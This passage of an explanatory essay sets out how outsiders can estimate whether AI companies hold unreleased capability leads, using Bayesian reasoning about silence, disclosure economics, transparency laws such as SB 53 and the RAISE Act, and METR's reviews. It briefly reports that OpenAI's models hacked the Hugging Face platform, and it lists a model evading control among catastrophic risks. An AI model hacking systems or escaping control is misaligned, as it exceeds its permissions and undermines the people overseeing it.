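Each announcement ends the private lead on solving that problem, because the public now knows a model can do it, but customers still can't use the model until it is released. The announcements also don't show how long the lead lasted. Anthropic's model might have found its counterexample a week or several months before the paper appeared, and checking and formalising a proof takes time.

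Released models might also have been able to do the same. Mathematicians had access to strong public models throughout the autumn but hadn't published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. This is some evidence of a private lead, but perhaps nobody had given those models the right problem and enough computing power. A fair test would give a released model the same instructions and resources as the internal one.

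A company's lead includes what it can afford to do with a model as well as how good the model is. According to Live Science (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One agent would need about a century of continuous work to match that. Hardly any outsider could pay for such an effort, even with an identical model.

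### The separate gap between open and closed models

Closed and open-weight models are both public, so the gap between them doesn't show how far companies' internal models are ahead of released ones, though people often confuse the two gaps. A company with a *closed* model lets customers send it requests but keeps the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the trained numbers that make an *open-weight* model work and run the model themselves.

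Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, or 8 points. Four months of progress at the long-term rate would be less than 5 points. The gap is probably larger than that because the best closed models improved unusually fast around that time, gaining 11 points between October 2025 and April 2026.

The internal lead and the open-weight lag can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company starts using a model in January and releases it in April, and an equally good open-weight model appears in August. The internal lead is three months and the open-weight lag is four. If the company had released the model in February, the internal lead would have been one month and the lag six. Open-weight developers would seem further behind, although they had done the same work.

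An earlier release might also help rivals catch up. Developers who can send requests to a stronger model can train their own model on its answers, a method called *distillation*. One person Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to hold back their best models partly for this reason, and to sell cheaper models distilled from them. Buck and Anders take the small lag between open-weight and closed models as a sign that leading companies have few important technical secrets. But they caution that if open-weight developers have been learning from closed models' answers, their own methods may be further behind than their models' scores suggest.

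## What can an outsider conclude when nothing has been shown?

A company that has shown nothing may have nothing to show, or may be keeping something private. The more likely it is that the company would have shown a capability by now if it had one, the stronger the evidence from its silence that it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the probability that the company has the capability despite its silence.

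### How much silence should change an estimate

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a certain company has a robot that can cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, and an 80 per cent chance that a company with such a robot would have shown it by now. The company has shown nothing. Out of 100 companies like this one, 30 would have the robot, and 24 of those would have shown it while 6 would not. The 70 companies without the robot would have shown nothing either. So 6 of the 76 companies that have shown nothing have the robot, and the outsider's estimate should fall from 30 to about 8 per cent.

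The general formula is:

chance after silence = p × (1 − s) ÷ [p × (1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Here *p* is the estimate before considering the silence, and *s* is the chance that a company with the capability would have shown it by now. If *s* is only 20 per cent, 24 of the 94 silent companies have the robot, and the estimate is still about 26 per cent. Two people who start with the same estimate can therefore reasonably disagree about what the silence means if one thinks the company wants publicity and the other thinks it fears its rivals.

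The value of *s* also depends on how much time the company has had to show the robot. Suppose that a company with the robot has an 80 per cent chance of showing it within a year, and that the chance is the same each month until it does.

| Months of silence | Chance it would have shown the robot by then | Estimate that it has the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 3 | 33% | 22% |
| 6 | 55% | 16% |
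| 12 | 80% | 8% |
| 24 | 96% | 2% |

The last figure is too low for most real cases, because a company that had no robot at the start could build one during those two years. A company's past silence is good evidence only about what it had at the time.

The formula also assumes that a company without the robot can't fake a demonstration, although Tesla's 2016 film suggests that a company can at least make its product look better than it is. This assumption has little effect here. If 5 per cent of the companies without the robot staged a convincing fake, the estimate after a year of silence would be 8.3 per cent instead of 7.9. The starting estimate matters much more, since an outsider who began at 60 per cent would still be at 23 per cent after the same year.

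### An announcement without a demonstration

Suppose the company announces that it has the robot but does not demonstrate it. If 80 per cent of companies with the robot and 5 per cent of those without it would make this announcement, then 24 companies with the robot and 3.5 without it do so. The estimated chance that the company has the robot rises from 30 to 87 per cent.

That result depends heavily on the 5 per cent:

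| Chance of announcing without the robot | Estimate after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
| 5% | 87% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 40% | 46% |
| 80% | 30% |

In the bottom row, companies make the announcement equally often whether or not they have the robot, so an outsider can't learn from it whether a company has one. The same is true of Ofek and Ergin Turut's weak forecaster, which always announces.

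An outsider can use a claim's wording to help estimate the chance that it is unfounded. A company that says its robot works today risks a lawsuit if that is false, but one that says a robot is coming next year has much more legal protection. The company may also sincerely expect to finish the robot by then. An estimate of 5 per cent might suit a specific claim about the present from a company with a good record, while a vague promise from a company that needs money could warrant 40 per cent or more.

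If a company announces a product and then doesn't demonstrate it, that is some evidence that the company doesn't have it. Suppose 90 per cent of companies that have the robot would demonstrate it publicly within nine months of announcing it. After nine months, only 2.4 of the 24 genuine companies would not have done so, compared with all 3.5 of the others. The estimated chance that a company without a demonstration has the robot therefore falls from 87 to 41 per cent. Apple's new Siri was in roughly this position in March 2025, nine months after Apple announced it.

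### Why silence can be bad news

These calculations treat *s* as fixed, but companies choose whether to speak, knowing that outsiders will interpret their silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that this can force almost everyone to disclose what they have, a process known as *unravelling*.

Suppose five companies have robots that can do 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of household tasks. Each company can prove its figure at no cost, and each wants investors to value it as highly as possible. Investors know the five figures but not which company has which, so they value any company that stays silent according to the average figure of all the silent companies.

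1. If all five stay silent, investors value each at 60. The companies at 80 and 100 do better by proving their figures.
2. The remaining three now average 40, so the company at 60 proves its figure.
3. The remaining two average 30, so the company at 40 proves its figure.
4. The only silent company left is the one at 20, and investors know exactly what it has.

No law required the companies to disclose their figures. Each did so to avoid being mistaken for a worse one. But the argument holds only if disclosure is free and believable, investors know that every company has a figure to disclose, and they draw the right conclusion from silence.

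AI companies may recently have provided a small example. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki published a chart of OpenAI's *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own chart in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. Now that two leading companies have published theirs, a third that refuses will look more like it has something to hide. But Pachocki and Kaplan were also proposing shared limits on AI development, so they had reasons to publish that the disclosure model leaves out. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to write code or solve scientific problems, so the charts leave outsiders unsure what the finished models can do.

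### When a company with good news stays silent

Disclosure usually costs a company something, because competitors read it too. Robert Verrecchia added this cost to the argument in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose that proving its figure costs a company 25 because it helps rivals. The company at 100 still discloses, since it ends up with 75 instead of 60. The other four then average 50, so the company at 80 also discloses and ends up with 55. The remaining three average 40. The company at 60 would end up with only 35 by disclosing, so it stays silent and the unravelling stops.

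Investors correctly value the three silent companies at 40 on average, but they can no longer tell a fairly good robot from a bad one. If speaking cost 45, even the company with the perfect robot would be left with only 55, so none of the companies would speak.

In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs every company the same, so the companies that stay silent are always the worse ones. This need not be true if the best discoveries are also the most useful to rivals. Suppose disclosure costs the company at 100 a total of 70 and costs the others nothing. The companies at 80 and 60 speak, while those at 20, 40 and 100 stay silent, and the average of the silent companies is 53. Investors then group the best robot with the two worst. IBM's attack on ciphers was a secret of this kind, since revealing it would have shown others how to use it.

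Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) dropped a different assumption, that outsiders know whether a company has anything to disclose. Disclosure is still free in this model. If each of the five robot makers has only an even chance of having finished its tests, and can prove nothing until it has, many of the silent companies are just not ready, so investors value a silent company at about 51. Companies that have finished testing and scored 60 or more will disclose their scores. Those that scored 20 or 40 can stay silent, because investors can't tell them from companies still testing.

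Both problems arise with AI companies. A customer knows that a carmaker has crash-test results, but outsiders don't know how many unreleased models Anthropic or Google has. Outsiders know about Anthropic's Model 2 only because the company chose to mention it.

### People are too trusting of silence

Even when disclosure is free and everyone knows there is something to disclose, people may not draw the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, a sender received a secret whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The sender could show the number to a receiver or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for high ones.

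If the unravelling argument were right, senders would show every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender said nothing. In practice, senders showed the high numbers but often hid the low ones, and receivers' guesses after silence were too high on average. For instance, if senders hide every 1 and half of the 2s, the average hidden number is 1.3, but a receiver who treats silence as uninformative would guess 3.

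Senders had a good idea of how receivers would behave, so hiding low numbers made sense. Receivers were too trusting when they got no feedback, but repeated feedback about the hidden numbers made them more sceptical. Outsiders who watch technology companies rarely get such feedback, since most hidden projects stay hidden.

Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found similar evidence in films that US distributors had withheld from critics before release. These films tended to be worse than average, but earned 10 to 30 per cent more at the US box office than comparable films that critics had reviewed. Some of the audience apparently didn't realise why there were no reviews.

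The experiment shows that people tend to think too little about why someone is silent. Someone who assumes that a quiet laboratory must have a breakthrough may be making the same mistake as the receivers. But the experiment doesn't show that silence from an AI company is usually bad news, because it left out the reasons that real companies have for hiding good news.

### What laws require companies to report

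A law that requires companies to disclose what they have makes silence much more informative. If every company with the cooking robot had to announce it, and 95 per cent obeyed, silence would reduce a 30 per cent estimate to 2 per cent. But if companies report to a regulator in confidence, only the regulator can draw that conclusion. The public hears nothing either way, so its estimate should stay at 30 per cent.

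The new laws on advanced AI mostly work in this confidential way. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally. It must also publish a report on each new model, but only when it "deploys" the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate the model does not count as deploying it.

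Companies send the risk summaries for models they use internally to California's Office of Emergency Services every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only officials with a specific need to know may see them, and the public can't obtain them with a records request.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of California's law. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the state dropped an earlier requirement for a yearly independent audit, with a redacted version for the public. It kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting serious incidents, and it will require large developers to register. Unlike California's law, the act also lets the regulator consider further publication requirements.

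| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | The same | Detailed reports when a model goes on the market |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Throughout a model's life |
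| What the public gets | Frameworks, reports on released models and, from 2027, anonymised incident totals | Frameworks, reports on released models and a list of developers | No set list of facts about internal use |

The European code requires a model report to describe how the company has used the model, including in developing other models. This would be very useful for dating internal deployment. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that a company doesn't have to write this report until it puts the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a general description of its safety procedures.

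Whether the EU's AI Act even covers such models is an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. The Act applies to an AI system that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment. But it exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and research and testing done before a system is put into service or sold. A company could argue that a model it uses only to help its researchers falls under one of these exemptions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that the exemptions should not apply if the research is meant to produce commercial models.

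### What the reports can miss

California's law concerns catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, by helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A model that could settle a famous mathematical problem might pose none of these risks, in which case the company could legally leave that ability out of its summary.

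The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were among the most capable in the world. The law would not require internal-use summaries for these models, although Anthropic may provide them anyway. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of covered models.

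*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies other problems. Both state laws mention using a model "extensively" inside a company without defining the term. A company could assess a model in January, improve it every day in February, and not have to report the changes until the next summary. Neither New York's law nor California's provides a way to check the summaries, whereas the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants. California's regulators also have no register of the companies the law covers, and they need private information about training to identify them.

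Lawmakers weakened California's bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted statements made in good faith from the ban on false statements. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI welcomes the law's transparency but argues that it is not enough on its own. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

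The best defence of the law is that it is a first step. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that AI changes too quickly for governments to write detailed rules now, so governments should first make companies produce evidence and then check it. Checking it requires a stronger system of independent evaluation, which they urge California to build. There are also good reasons for some of the secrecy. The legislature found that publishing the summaries could threaten public safety, and a summary that explained how a model breaks into computers would help criminals.

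Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies would publish a few broad facts about their internal models and give the details to regulators or trusted reviewers. The public might learn how an internal model scores on well-known tests, how long it works without human direction, and what share of the company's internal AI computing goes to it. Companies would update the scores after each major change or every 90 days, whichever came first. Outsiders would learn much more about a private lead than they do under present laws, but the disclosures could also make competitors speed up. If one company revealed that it had moved most of its computing to internal research, others might feel they had to follow.

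Anthropic has volunteered some figures of this kind. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. But a company is most likely to volunteer the measurements it is happy with.

### What reviewers with private access can add

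Reviewers can tell outsiders whether a company's public evidence supports its conclusions. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what METR's staff saw in private. Anthropic gave them an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up its research, and the questions from its staff survey about using the model. They had also seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version.

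METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. Too few people had taken part, the questions were not detailed enough, and earlier METR research suggested that people judge such things badly. Even if ten randomly chosen employees all say that a model couldn't do their job, as many as 26 per cent of all employees might disagree. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument covered only the full automation of research, although a model could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before then.

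METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because the model had proved incapable of such research in METR's own tests, and because there were no public reports of the model automating any important field.

That last reason is a fairly good argument from silence. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so many people had used it by May, and some of them would probably have said so if it could replace a research team. In terms of Bayes' rule, *s* was high. The same argument would be almost worthless for Model 2, because nobody outside Anthropic could try it.

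Reviewers can also compare companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning and private information about the companies' pace of progress. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary, says METR found none of these models significantly more capable than the best publicly documented ones as of 19 May. If the summary is accurate, this is useful evidence against a large hidden lead that spring. But the comparison dates from about two months after the testing, so a lead of a few weeks could have disappeared by then. The summary also says any company could have left the exercise without the public being told, so the four published results may be a favourable selection.

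In the later assessment at Anthropic, METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic had removed something important to the findings, which guarded against this sort of hidden gap. That solves the problem in Dye's model, where a company can hide bad results by letting people think it has no results at all.

Public data alone may also make an acceleration look like a one-time jump. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and was otherwise no faster than before. That explanation no longer fits when the internal models are included, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate, though this difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

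### A procedure for outsiders

Most outsiders will never see private data, but they can still make a reasonable estimate. Suppose there is a rumour that an AI company has a model that can do a researcher's job. An outsider could take four steps:

1. **Name the claim.** "Can do a researcher's job" is too vague to be true or false. A better version is that the model completes at least eight in ten week-long research tasks without help, on tasks that staff choose. The outsider then picks a starting estimate, ideally from how often similar rumours have proved true. Here it is 30 per cent.
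2. **Estimate the company's motive to show it.** The company would gain customers and investors by showing the model, but might help its rivals or alarm regulators. *AI Behind Closed Doors* argues that companies may increasingly keep such systems to themselves. The outsider might therefore guess that the company would show it within six months only 40 per cent of the time.
3. **Set a time window.** If the model could have existed for six months, silence lowers the estimate to 20 per cent. If it could have existed for only two, the estimate should still be about 27 per cent.
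4. **Look for indirect traces.** These are things the company would find hard to hide, such as job advertisements, patents, unusual spending on computing, or an unnamed model in a safety report.

To use a trace as evidence, the outsider needs to estimate how often it would appear if the claim were false. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the company has the model, and then sees it advertise for people to supervise AI research agents. If 60 per cent of companies with the model would do this, compared with 20 per cent of those without it, the advertisement is three times as likely if the claim is true, and the estimate rises to 43 per cent. If the outsider looks for such an advertisement and finds none, the estimate falls from 20 to 11 per cent. A newspaper article based on the same advertisement shouldn't change the estimate further, because it isn't separate evidence.

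Some indirect evidence is weaker than it looks. Kaplan reports that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high, so an outsider who inferred a model's strength from them could have been badly wrong. Warnings from staff are also hard to interpret. Mowshowitz argues that METR's findings about Anthropic should have surprised few people, because insiders had been saying publicly for some time that AI was advancing dangerously fast. Those insiders turned out to have good reasons, but employees of a company with an ordinary model might sincerely say the same thing. Executives can also attract investment by describing their technology as powerful, so such warnings should usually change an outsider's estimate only a little.

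The outsider should then repeat the calculation with other plausible numbers. If the company's chance of showing the model is between 20 and 80 per cent, and the advertisement is between one and a half and four times as likely when the claim is true, the final estimate ranges from 11 to 58 per cent. Reporting only the middle of that range would be misleading. It would be better to find out how the company handled its last few models, since that would narrow the most uncertain number.
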